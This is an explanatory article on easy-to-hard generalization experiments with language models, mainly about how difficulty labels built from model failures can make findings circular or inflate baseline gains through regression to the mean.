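# Circularity of model-derived difficulty in easy-to-hard generalization experiments

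## What easy-to-hard experiments test and why they need a difficulty label

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, using questions that usually have a definite answer, such as school science questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles. They are interested in it because training a model usually requires people to supply correct answers or judge the model's own, which people do well for easy problems and badly for hard ones. If what a model learns from easy problems carries over, developers can train it on problems that people can answer or judge reliably and still use it on harder ones.

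How accurately people label hard problems depends on the field. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Experts also make mistakes when writing questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit the physics part of a well-known expert-written test and discarded 86 of its 202 text-only questions as flawed. Hard problems can also take experts a long time to solve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations, a typical one of which takes a world expert up to a day. The AI system GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right for under $3 each, and several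 answers first marked wrong proved right when the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

In AI safety the worry goes beyond exam questions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, so nobody could train the assistant by marking its work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count training on easier tasks and relying on generalization as one of the two leading ways out. (The other is to make the hard judgment itself checkable, for instance by breaking it into smaller pieces.)

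### The standard experiment

An experimenter starts with a set of problems whose answers are known and gives each one a difficulty label, which is used to sort the problems into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues, for example, labeled American grade-school science questions by school grade, counting grades 3 to 5 as easy, grade 8 as hard, and the grades between as neither. The experimenter then trains one copy of a model on easy problems and another on the same number of hard problems, and gives a third no training examples. All three copies are tested on the same hard problems, none of which were used in training.

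"Training" here can mean adjusting the model's internal weights, fitting a small classifier on top of them, or putting ten solved examples into the prompt before the test question. Using the same number of training examples for each copy matters more than the method, because a copy that saw more examples might do better for that reason alone. This requirement also constrains the design. Hase and colleagues had only 603 college-level questions in one of their datasets, and they needed these both to train the hard copy and to test every copy. They limited most of their training sets to 160 items so that enough hard questions remained for the test, and repeated each experiment with five random draws of training items.

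The copy trained on hard items is there as a ceiling. In the situation that motivates all this, people could not have labelled its training data. It shows how well the model would do if they could. The untrained copy supplies the floor, which is the zero-shot baseline: the model's score on the hard set with no training examples. Hase and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

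SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the hard set. "Easy" is the score after training on easy items, "Hard" is the score after training on hard items, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline. Suppose the model answers 40% of the hard questions correctly zero-shot, 52% after training on easy items, and 55% after training on hard items. Easy training gained 12 points and hard training gained 15, so the SGR is 12/15, or 80%. An SGR of 100% would mean that training on easy items helped as much as training on hard ones, and 0% that it didn't help at all. The SGR is negative if easy training makes the model worse. Hase and colleagues mostly found values between 70% and 100%.

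A high SGR doesn't mean a model is reliable. The model in the example has an SGR of 80% but still gets 48% of the hard questions wrong. The ratio is also unstable when hard training improves the score only slightly. If hard training raises the score from 40% to 42% and easy training raises it to 41%, the SGR is 50%. Getting four more questions right by chance on a 400-question test would raise the easy-trained score to 42% and the SGR to 100%. The three raw scores are therefore worth checking when a study reports them.

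The "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues is a similar measure, but its baseline is the score of the small, weak model that supplies the training answers for a large, strong one. Hase and colleagues preferred the zero-shot baseline because a strong model without training on the task often beats a weak model that has had some, and a baseline set too low makes any training look good.

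Later studies vary the setup. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels, with human annotations only for levels 1 to 3, and aimed to improve performance on levels 4 and 5. As part of their approach, they trained a grader on the easy problems and used it to supervise a second model's training on the hard ones, reasoning that the ability to judge answers may carry over better than the ability to produce them. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses even easier training problems, which the model already solves without mistakes.

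### Where the label comes from

None of these numbers means anything until somebody has decided which items are hard, and there are three broad ways to decide.

Model-derived difficulty is based on how models perform on an item. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the recorded answers of thousands of language models and deliberately excluded human opinion. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used the size of the smallest model that consistently gets the item right.

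Human-derived difficulty can be the school grade at which a question appears, an expert's rating, how long people took on the question, or how many of them answered it correctly.

Structural difficulty is a property of the problem or its solution, most often the number of reasoning steps. Hase and colleagues classify step counts and question length as human measures, which is defensible because people wrote the solutions. But a step count isn't based on anyone's attempt at the problem, and it can misstate the difficulty for people as easily as for models.

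The supervision motive points fairly clearly to human measures of difficulty, because what matters is whether a person can label the item correctly. Hase and colleagues define easy and hard data in these terms. Human and model measures may disagree. Burns and colleagues warn that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and the reverse. Kordi and colleagues give counting as a task that people find easy and language models can struggle with. A hard set full of counting problems would be a poor proxy for problems beyond human judgment.

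There is still a case for using models to measure difficulty. Human ratings are coarse and expensive, and most datasets have none. Kordi and colleagues add that difficulty for models is the relevant kind when studying how a model generalizes from one difficulty level to another. They suspect that reliance on human judgments of difficulty is one reason earlier studies disagreed. Hase and colleagues, who used one model-derived measure alongside six others, used it to let items that a weak model gets wrong stand in for items that people get wrong, with a stronger model as the student. This is reasonable as long as it is treated as an analogy.

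### The circularity question

Model-derived labels make it difficult to tell which findings about models on the hard set are discoveries. If "hard" means "models fail it", some of those findings may follow from the definition.

Suppose a teacher gives this year's class the twenty questions from last year's exam that most pupils got wrong. If the class does badly, the teacher learns very little about it, since similar pupils had already found these questions hard. Now suppose that a randomly chosen half of the class first spends a month on easy questions and then scores ten points higher than the other half. That difference comes from the lessons, not from how the exam questions were chosen.

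When the difficulty labels in an easy-to-hard experiment come from models, a low zero-shot score on the hard set follows mostly from how "hard" was defined. So does a graph on which accuracy falls as the difficulty label rises. How much follows from the definition depends on how closely the tested model, which trains on easy items and then faces the hard ones, resembles the labelling models, whose failures produced the labels. If the tested model is one of the labelling models and the experimenter reuses the same answers, the low score is guaranteed, whereas the score of a model that played no part in the labelling can be informative. Kordi and colleagues tried their labels on a family of models that had played no part in making them, and accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest. They rightly offer this as a check on the labels. It is evidence that different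 language models struggle with the same questions, but it doesn't show what any of them would learn from easy ones.

Easy-to-hard experiments test how much a model improves on hard items after training on easy ones, and whether training on hard items would have helped more. A table of past successes and failures does not determine these results, which could go either way under any difficulty label.

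The SGR subtracts the zero-shot baseline in both its numerator and its denominator. This cancels any bias from the difficulty labels if the untrained model is tested alongside the trained one, on the same questions and under the same conditions. But if the baseline reuses the answers that selected the questions, the untrained model is guaranteed to have failed them, and part of the apparent gain would appear without any training.

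When difficulty is measured by school grade or step count, lower model accuracy on harder questions is an empirical finding, though a modest one. Hase and colleagues tested whether language models do worse on questions that people consider harder, and found that they did on the measures the study focused on. The result could have gone the other way because a question's grade level was assigned without using a model.

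### The hard set is always a stand-in

Every easy-to-hard study, whatever difficulty label it uses, needs correct answers to score a model on the hard set, but no such answers are available for the problems that motivate the research. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and allow themselves the answers "for scientific and evaluation purposes". Hase and colleagues list it among their limitations. They could test only on data that people had already labelled reliably, and their results may not extend to questions where almost no human effort produces a reliable answer, such as unsolved scientific ones. Their hard set goes up only to college level, where questions are hard for most people but can still be written and marked by someone.

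There is reason to expect that testing on questions with known answers will overstate how well the method works on questions that no human has answered. Hase and colleagues suspect that a few easy examples teach a model little and mostly draw out what it already knows. For a college question, the relevant knowledge is common in the model's pretraining text, and they could not rule out that the test question and its answer are there too. No such text exists for a question that no human has answered. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own setup, and guess that knowledge absent from the pretraining text will be harder to draw out.

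Making the hard set harder does not solve the problem, because the answer key becomes less reliable as the questions get harder, as in the physics audit. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task without being able to evaluate performance on it. They suggest stand-ins that come somewhat closer to the target, such as tasks that an expert can check and a non-expert cannot, or finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff.

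Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are also too clean, which makes the published results overoptimistic. These sets seldom have three problems that can arise in real use: the data may contain a feature that is more salient to the model than truth, correct and incorrect examples may be badly imbalanced, and some questions may have no answer that the model could know. The team built datasets with these problems and used them to test a range of methods that use no labels, along with an easy-to-hard method. That method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

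No method did well on every test. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all of them, including the easy-to-hard classifier, sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic. The easy-to-hard classifier did do well at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. Training on number comparisons protected it from the lopsided command data. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

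This is weak evidence against easy-to-hard training in general. It concerns one kind of classifier with one very narrow easy set, and Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning of the whole model and concede that some of their datasets are not very realistic. But the argument about test sets does not depend on those details. A method can do well on clean benchmark questions and then rely on the wrong feature in messier data, and the team could see this happen only because they had the correct answers. On a task that people cannot judge, the same failure would go unnoticed, possibly until it did serious damage.

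## How model failures are turned into difficulty labels

To get difficulty labels from models, a researcher runs one or more models on every item, scores each item from the results, and chooses a cutoff between easy and hard. Published studies do this in four main ways, which differ in how much a label depends on any one model and whether the tested model can be among the labelling models.

### Questions that simple programs get wrong

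*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Simple programs could already answer many of these, and the team worried that rising scores would reflect progress on those alone. They therefore ran two such programs on every question and put the questions that both got wrong into a separate Challenge Set.

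Both programs use the same collection of web text, about 50 billion words long. The retrieval program combines the question with each answer option in turn and enters the combined text into a search engine. Each option gets the search engine's score for the best-matching sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and one with the option. The program chooses the option with the highest score.

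The co-occurrence program measures how often words and short phrases from the question appear near those from each option. For two phrases x and y it computes their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both phrases occur within the same ten-word window, and p(x) p(y) is what it would be if the phrases were unrelated. The program averages the formula's value over all pairs of phrases and picks the option with the highest average. It easily finds that a barometer measures pressure, because the two words often occur together. But it fails on a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking, because "mineral" occurs more often with "hardness" than with the correct answer, "luster". The retrieval program fails too, so the question goes into the Challenge Set.

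The rule puts 2,590 questions in the Challenge Set and 5,197 in the Easy Set. A question counts as easy if either program answers it correctly, even by luck. If both programs guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²), so the Easy Set probably contains some questions that neither program could answer except by guessing.

The two programs score 1% and 2% on the Challenge Set's test questions, entirely from partial credit for ties. Clark and colleagues say these scores are low by design. When they gave the retrieval program a different collection of text, it scored 20%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. They suspect that some of the same misleading sentences appear in both collections. None of the other systems they tried did significantly better than guessing, partly because nearly all of them begin with a similar retrieval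 step. Other systems can therefore share some of the labelling programs' failures.

The ARC label may no longer separate hard questions from easy ones very well for today's language models, although none of them was one of the two programs used to produce it. Llama-2-70b, the main model that Hase and colleagues tested, got 86% of the questions in the combined easy and hard sets right with no training examples.

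*RealMath* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, applies a similar rule with several older, weaker language models in place of the two programs. A question is hard if none of them answers it correctly, which was true of 69% of the questions drawn from computer science papers. The newer model DeepSeek-R1 then got all the easy questions right and only 12% of the hard ones. Since DeepSeek-R1 was not a labelling model, this is some evidence that the labels carry over. (Some dataset builders go further and discard every item that current models get right, which is called adversarial filtering.)

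### Loss under weaker models

Loss shows how close a model came to the correct answer, which a record of right and wrong answers doesn't. It is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Hase and colleagues based their only model-derived measure on loss and called it minimum description length. The name comes from data compression, where a message takes fewer bits to send if the receiver's model gives it a high probability.

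Hase and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions from a dataset, 900 of them for training. They took four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon-7b, Mistral-7b, Persimmon-8b and Llama-1-7b) and trained separate copies of each on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples. Each copy assigned a probability to the correct answer to every remaining question, and the team averaged these probabilities over the five training sizes and then over the four models. A question gets a higher average if the models can answer it after seeing five examples than if they need 900. For experiments that put examples in the prompt, the team used a simpler version with no training.

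The 30% of questions on which the models did worst are labeled hard, the 30% on which they did best are labeled easy, and the middle 40% get neither label. Because these cutoffs are relative, some questions are always labeled hard, even if the models do well on all of them.

A question can also count as hard by this measure even if the models answer it correctly. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and incorrectly if one of them has 0.5, but the loss is the same in both cases.

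Hase and colleagues dropped the description-length measure for GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, because the four models had extremely high loss on it. They note that the measure is valid only when the models are reasonably good at the task. GSM8K has no answer options, so a model must produce the number, and even the much larger Llama-2-70b got only 5% of the problems right without examples. If small models give almost no probability to any correct answer, the differences between problems may reflect something incidental, such as how the solution is worded. The percentile cuts would still split the problems into easy and hard, but the labels would mean little.

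Because the small models stand in for people, the tested model should not be one of them. The tested model, Llama-2-70b, meets this condition, although one of the small models, Llama-1-7b, comes from the previous generation of the same family.

### One model's pass rate

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used this variation to label training problems by difficulty. Before any training, they had the model attempt each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems five times and each of 125 puzzles about tracking shuffled objects ten times. A problem's pass rate is the fraction of attempts that were correct. They labeled the 10% of problems with the lowest pass rates hard and the 10% with the highest easy, then trained a separate copy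 of the model on each group.

These labels are coarse because five attempts allow only six possible pass rates. Many problems therefore tie, and the 10% cutoff can fall among problems with the same pass rate. For the puzzles, the hardest 10% is only 12 items. Pikus and colleagues also tried a fixed cutoff, counting a problem as one the model gets wrong if its pass rate was below 25%, which with five attempts means at most one success. A problem that the model would solve 30% of the time in the long run has a 53% chance of falling below this cutoff.

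*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) sorts questions into five difficulty groups of equal size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that equal groups work badly when models differ in ability. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a pass rate above 80% on 76% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, so even its second-hardest fifth would consist mostly of problems it solves more than 80% of the time. The paper instead uses fixed pass-rate thresholds: below 10% is hard, 10% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is easy.

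The strictest rules label a problem hard only if a model fails every attempt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calls a problem hard if none of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, easy if all do, and medium otherwise. The number of attempts makes a big difference. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 128. *POPE* (2026) uses up to 128 attempts and allows about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each, since a solution cut off midway would count as a failure.

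Pass-rate labels are common in research on reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and a program marks its answers. Pikus and colleagues used a method that trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. Training problems therefore need to be chosen by how hard they are for the model being trained, so the labelling model and the tested model are the same on purpose. The labels do differ between models. Out of 1,000 GSM8K problems, 343 fell below the 25% line for Phi-4 and 409 for Qwen3-4B.

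Labelling difficulty by pass rate becomes circular when researchers use the labels to sort test questions. Pikus and colleagues avoided this by labelling only training problems and scoring the trained models on separate test questions, which they had not selected by pass rate. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) divides 3,675 medical test questions into five levels using 16 attempts by the model QwQ-32B. It sets the boundaries so that QwQ-32B's accuracy falls in a roughly straight line across the levels. This guarantees the decline for QwQ-32B, but not for the other models, which also did worse at the harder levels.

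*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) labels problems by the result of training. It counts a problem as hard if the model's initial pass rate is below 10%. Among the hard problems that the model solves at least once during training, it calls a problem unlearnable if the fully trained model still solves it in less than 10% of 32 attempts. This definition guarantees that unlearnable problems show little improvement, so a study has to look for something else they have in common.

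All of these pass rates require an answer key. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* also tests a label that doesn't, which is the average score a separate grading model gives to 2,048 attempts at each question. These labels led to similar trends. In principle, researchers could use this method on problems whose answers nobody knows, but the labels would then depend on how well the grader can judge attempts at them.

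### A Rasch model fitted to thousands of models

A single model may fail a question for reasons specific to that model, but this matters less when difficulty is based on a large pool of models. Kordi and colleagues used every model that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for benchmark results, had evaluated on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
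| BBH | Assorted reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

Some of these items had already been selected for difficulty. The ARC questions come from the Challenge Set, and the MATH problems are all from Level 5, the hardest level in that dataset. An item labeled "easy" in either set is therefore easy only compared with other items already classed as hard.

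For each dataset separately, Kordi and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing. It gives each solver an ability and each item a difficulty, and assumes that nothing else affects the chance of success:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units lower, 5%. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues then sorted the items by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins, which they used for both training and testing.

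### A small table, worked through

Suppose five models, A to E, each answer six items once. In the table, 1 is a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one. Model C also attempts each item five more times, to give a pass rate for each item. The abilities and difficulties come from fitting a Rasch model to the answers, with the average difficulty set to zero. All the other numbers are invented.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Models correct | Rasch difficulty | C's successes in five attempts |
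|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Items correct | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| Ability | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −2.0 | | | |

If the hard set is the hardest half of the items, it contains items 3, 5 and 6 by C's pass rates and items 4, 5 and 6 by the Rasch difficulties. C usually fails item 3, which most models can do, and usually passes item 4, which most models can't.

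If the experimenter labels the items by C's pass rate and scores C on the same attempts, C succeeds in 1 of 15 attempts on its own hard set and 12 of 15 on the other items. Under the Rasch labels, C answered one of the three hard items correctly, and A answered two. A model used for labelling can still answer hard items correctly, as long as there are other models in the pool.

The Rasch difficulties put the items in exactly the same order as the number of models that got them right, including the ties. In the best fit, the models' predicted chances of success on each item add up to the number of models that succeeded. For item 6 the chances are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.02, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. The sum for every item uses the same five abilities, and each chance falls as the difficulty rises, so an item that fewer models got right must have a higher difficulty.

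*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) notes that the row and column totals are "sufficient statistics" for the Rasch model, which means that once the fit has the totals, it makes no further use of which model solved which item. For example, A and C solved item 4, while A, the strongest model, failed item 5 and E, the weakest, solved it. The fitted model gives E only a 7% chance of solving item 5, but the two items still get the same difficulty. Item 5 might have a wrong answer in the key, or E might have guessed, but the difficulty score doesn't distinguish either case from ordinary hardness.

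This argument holds only if every model attempts every item. Suppose only A and B attempt one new item, only D and E attempt another, and one model in each pair succeeds. Both items have a 50% success rate, but the first is clearly harder because stronger models attempted it. Unlike the success rate, the Rasch model accounts for this difference, and with the abilities above it would give the items difficulties of about 1.5 and −1.5. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies incomplete tables like this one, where which solver attempts which item is random.

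Kordi and colleagues report that not every leaderboard model was tested on every benchmark. But they fitted each benchmark separately, and a model tested on a benchmark normally answers all of its questions, so each table should be complete or close to it. Their fitting method is approximate and differs slightly from the one used for the small table, but it should give almost the same order. For their ten bins, the Rasch model is almost no improvement on average accuracy, though they present it as one because it estimates difficulty and ability together. The fit also places items on a scale where the distances between them are meaningful, but cutting the list into equal bins keeps only the order. In practice, an item is in the hardest bin because a smaller share of leaderboard models got it right than items in the other bins. That is a reasonable label, but the Rasch fit supplies no independent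 evidence that the item is difficult.

Kordi and colleagues checked the stability of the item order by refitting the model on random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the language models. The order barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.998 to 1.000. Even a quarter of the smallest pool is more than a thousand models, which is enough to estimate an item's success rate to within about three percentage points. The check shows that they had plenty of models, but it doesn't show that a different kind of model would produce the same order, because a random subset has roughly the same mix of models as the whole pool.

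More complex versions of the Rasch model can rank questions differently than success rates do. They add parameters for each question, such as how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones or how easily a model can guess the answer. Kordi and colleagues tried several of these versions and found the results unstable. One placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, because the added parameters could account for the failures without a high difficulty score. Kordi and colleagues had good reason to choose the simple version, though it doesn't account for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

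Under this procedure, the tested model can be among the labelling models, and it may well have been in this study. The study collected results for all the models on the leaderboard and mentions no step to remove the seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models that were later trained. Including them matters much less than it would for a pass rate, because in a pool of 4,354 models, one model's answer changes an item's success rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Removing all seven would hardly move any items between bins. The larger concern is how closely the seven resemble the rest of the pool, which removing them would not change.

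## What selecting failed items does to a score before any training

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on a pool of problems, keeps the ones it got wrong, and tests the same model on those again without training it. The model hasn't changed, so apart from chance, its second score reflects how the experimenter picked the problems. In an easy-to-hard experiment, any error in the zero-shot baseline carries over into the gains measured against it.

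### Low scores that the definition guarantees

If "hard" means "the tested model failed it", strong and weak models both score zero on the attempts that produced the labels, and differ only in how many problems they failed. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, ran models of five sizes on a set of competition mathematics problems and kept the problems each model failed on all 100 attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, left 493 problems unsolved, and the largest, with 32 billion, left 178.

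A definition of difficulty can also determine the measured result of training. Suppose the experimenter trains a copy of the model on easy items, tests it on the whole pool, and labels the items it gets wrong as hard. Its easy-to-hard accuracy is then zero by construction, even if training raised its accuracy on the pool from 40% to 90%. The SGR would make easy training look harmful. The untrained model and the hard-trained copy fail on somewhat different items, so they would get some of these hard items right, perhaps 5% and 15%, and the SGR would be (0 − 5)/(15 − 5), or −50%. Nobody is likely to do this openly, but the "unlearnable" problems of the previous section come close, because their label depends on the failures of the fully trained model.

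The guarantee weakens when the labelling model is only a relative of the tested one. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, checks how much this matters. A panel of models from five companies helped choose its items, and models from those companies also appear on its leaderboard. For each company, the team rescored every model on the items chosen without consulting that company's panel model. If related models share blind spots, the company's own models should gain more from this than the others. OpenAI's models lost 0.014 relative to the rest and Google's gained 0.022. A perfect score is 1, and the noise in a single model's score is 0.03 to 0.04. The effect is too small to matter for these two families, although M-GATE still advises caution about the panel models and their relatives. The effect could well be larger with a single labelling model instead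 of a panel.

### Why an untrained model does better the second time

A model sometimes fails an item by chance. Suppose it solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the experimenter labels the item hard if the model fails it k times in a row. The item then gets this label with probability (1 − p)^k. With four attempts, that is 66% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.5. The hard set therefore consists mostly of items the model rarely solves, plus some it solves fairly often but happened to miss.

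The model's expected score on one fresh attempt at the hard set is

E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over all items in the original pool. The denominator is the share of the pool that ends up in the hard set. The numerator is the share that ends up there and that the model then solves on the next attempt.

The simplest assumption about how p varies is that every value between 0 and 1 is equally common. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1). Since p(1 − p)^k equals (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(k+1), its average is 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), which is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives an expected score of 1/(k + 2) on a new attempt. The untrained model, which scored zero on the attempts used for selection, now scores 33% if the items were selected after one failure, 17% after four and 10% after eight. This increase involves no learning. It is regression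 to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme score to score less extremely when measured again.

Requiring more failures for selection shrinks this rebound only if the study scores single attempts. Many studies instead give the model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Under the same assumption, the model fails another k attempts on E[(1 − p)^(2k)] / E[(1 − p)^k] = (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of the hard set, so it solves the other k/(2k + 1).

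| Failures used to select (k) | Solved on one fresh attempt | Solved at least once in k fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 44% |
| 8 | 10% | 47% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 50% |

These percentages are illustrative and depend on the spread of p. If p is always 0 or 1, the score doesn't rebound, because a single failure proves the model can't solve the item. At the other extreme, if p is 0.3 for every item, the failures are pure luck and the score returns to 30% however many failures the experimenter required.

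Having the model always pick its most probable next word doesn't always force p to be 0 or 1. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains* with an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B on 200 competition problems. Between two runs, the verdict changed on 16 problems when the model handled 64 requests at a time and on 4 when it handled them one by one. On a larger set of problems that the model solves about half the time, 18.9% of verdicts changed. So removing deliberate randomness reduces the rebound but doesn't eliminate it, and the rebound is largest for items near the model's limit.

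Labels from a large pool of models, like those of Kordi and colleagues, largely avoid this problem because random variation in the tested model's results hardly affects them.

### How large the rebound is in practice

Labiad and colleagues measured this effect carefully because their experiment depended on it. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had failed on all of 128 attempts, then gave the same model 1,280 new attempts at each. In a typical batch of 128 attempts, it solved about 19.5% of the problems at least once. An even spread of p would have given 50%, so the problem pool evidently held many more items with p near zero than an even spread would. On the smaller sets, which they had built from problems with 100 failed attempts, the five models solved between 11% and 18% at least once in 50 new attempts. A model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,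 solved 25% of its own set.

Labiad and colleagues set out to train a small model to write hints for the large one. The large model solved 39.2% of the 1,000 problems within 128 attempts with hints and 19.0% without them, a gain of about 20 points. If they had used the zero from the selecting run as their baseline, the gain would have looked like 39 points, nearly half of it rebound.

Xu and colleagues found the same effect in a statistic called the expansion rate, which is meant to show whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Of the problems the model never solved in k attempts before training, it is the share that the model solves at least once in k attempts afterwards. They computed it with no training between the two sets of attempts. In one run of 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B failed to solve 25 of 60 problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics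 contest. In a second run it solved 7 of those 25, an expansion rate of 0.280. Over all 110 ordered pairs among eleven such runs, the rate was 0.176. Requiring two successes instead of one lowered it to 0.058.

Models trained on their own answers scored between 0.167 and 0.364. Single pairs of untrained runs scored between 0 and 0.364, so the statistic can't show that this training had any effect. It does distinguish models trained on a stronger model's answers, which scored between 0.545 and 0.667, above the range that the rebound produced without training.

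The statistic comes from *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of school-level competition problems that open models failed in 1,024 attempts. *MATH-Beyond* takes each untrained model's score on the problems that model failed to be zero, and counts every later success by a trained version as expansion. Four models trained with reinforcement learning solved 5% to 21% of the problems, and two trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66%. Some of the lower figures may be no more than an untrained model would get from another 1,024 attempts. Subtracting the 18% or 20% from the other two studies would not reliably correct them, because the rebound depends on the model and the problems. The error favors the trained models, so if anything it strengthens the main conclusion that reinforcement learning had added little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues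 also tell users of the benchmark to test the untrained model first, though they expect a score near zero.

Selecting successes has the opposite effect and inflates the baseline score on easy items. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalyzed a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can consult. Each agent had at most three runs at a task under each condition. On tasks where an agent had scored at least 80% without skills, adding them appeared to lower its score by 16.1 percentage points. On runs not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An experimenter who labels items easy because the model solved them, and reuses those successes as the baseline, could similarly conclude by mistake that training on hard items damages performance on easy ones.

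### What a false baseline does to the SGR

Suppose an experimenter keeps the items that a model failed three times in a row. With p evenly spread, the untrained model's true score on this hard set is 1/(3 + 2), or 20%. Easy training raises it to 22% and hard training to 30%. Easy training therefore recovers only 2 of the 10 points gained from hard training, for an SGR of 20%.

If the experimenter instead takes the untrained score from the run used to select the items, that score is 0. The gains become 22 and 30 points, and the SGR becomes 22/30, or 73%, which is within the range that Hase and colleagues reported as evidence of strong easy-to-hard generalization. The next table keeps the untrained score at 20% and the hard-trained score at 30%, and varies only the effect of easy training.

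| Score after easy training | SGR with the true baseline (20%) | SGR with the selecting run's baseline (0%) | Hard-trained minus easy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | −20% | 60% | 12 points |
| 20% | 0% | 67% | 10 points |
| 22% | 20% | 73% | 8 points |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

With the false baseline, easy training that does nothing gets an SGR of 67%, and easy training that makes the model worse gets 60%. The reason is that a baseline b points too low adds b to both gains:

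(easy gain + b) / (hard gain + b)

As b grows, it swamps the real gains and the ratio moves toward 100%. The smaller the real gains, the less it takes.

Hase and colleagues avoided this error because they did not use the tested model's zero-shot answers to label difficulty. When the same model labels the items and is tested on them, measuring the baseline on fresh attempts also removes the effect of luck.

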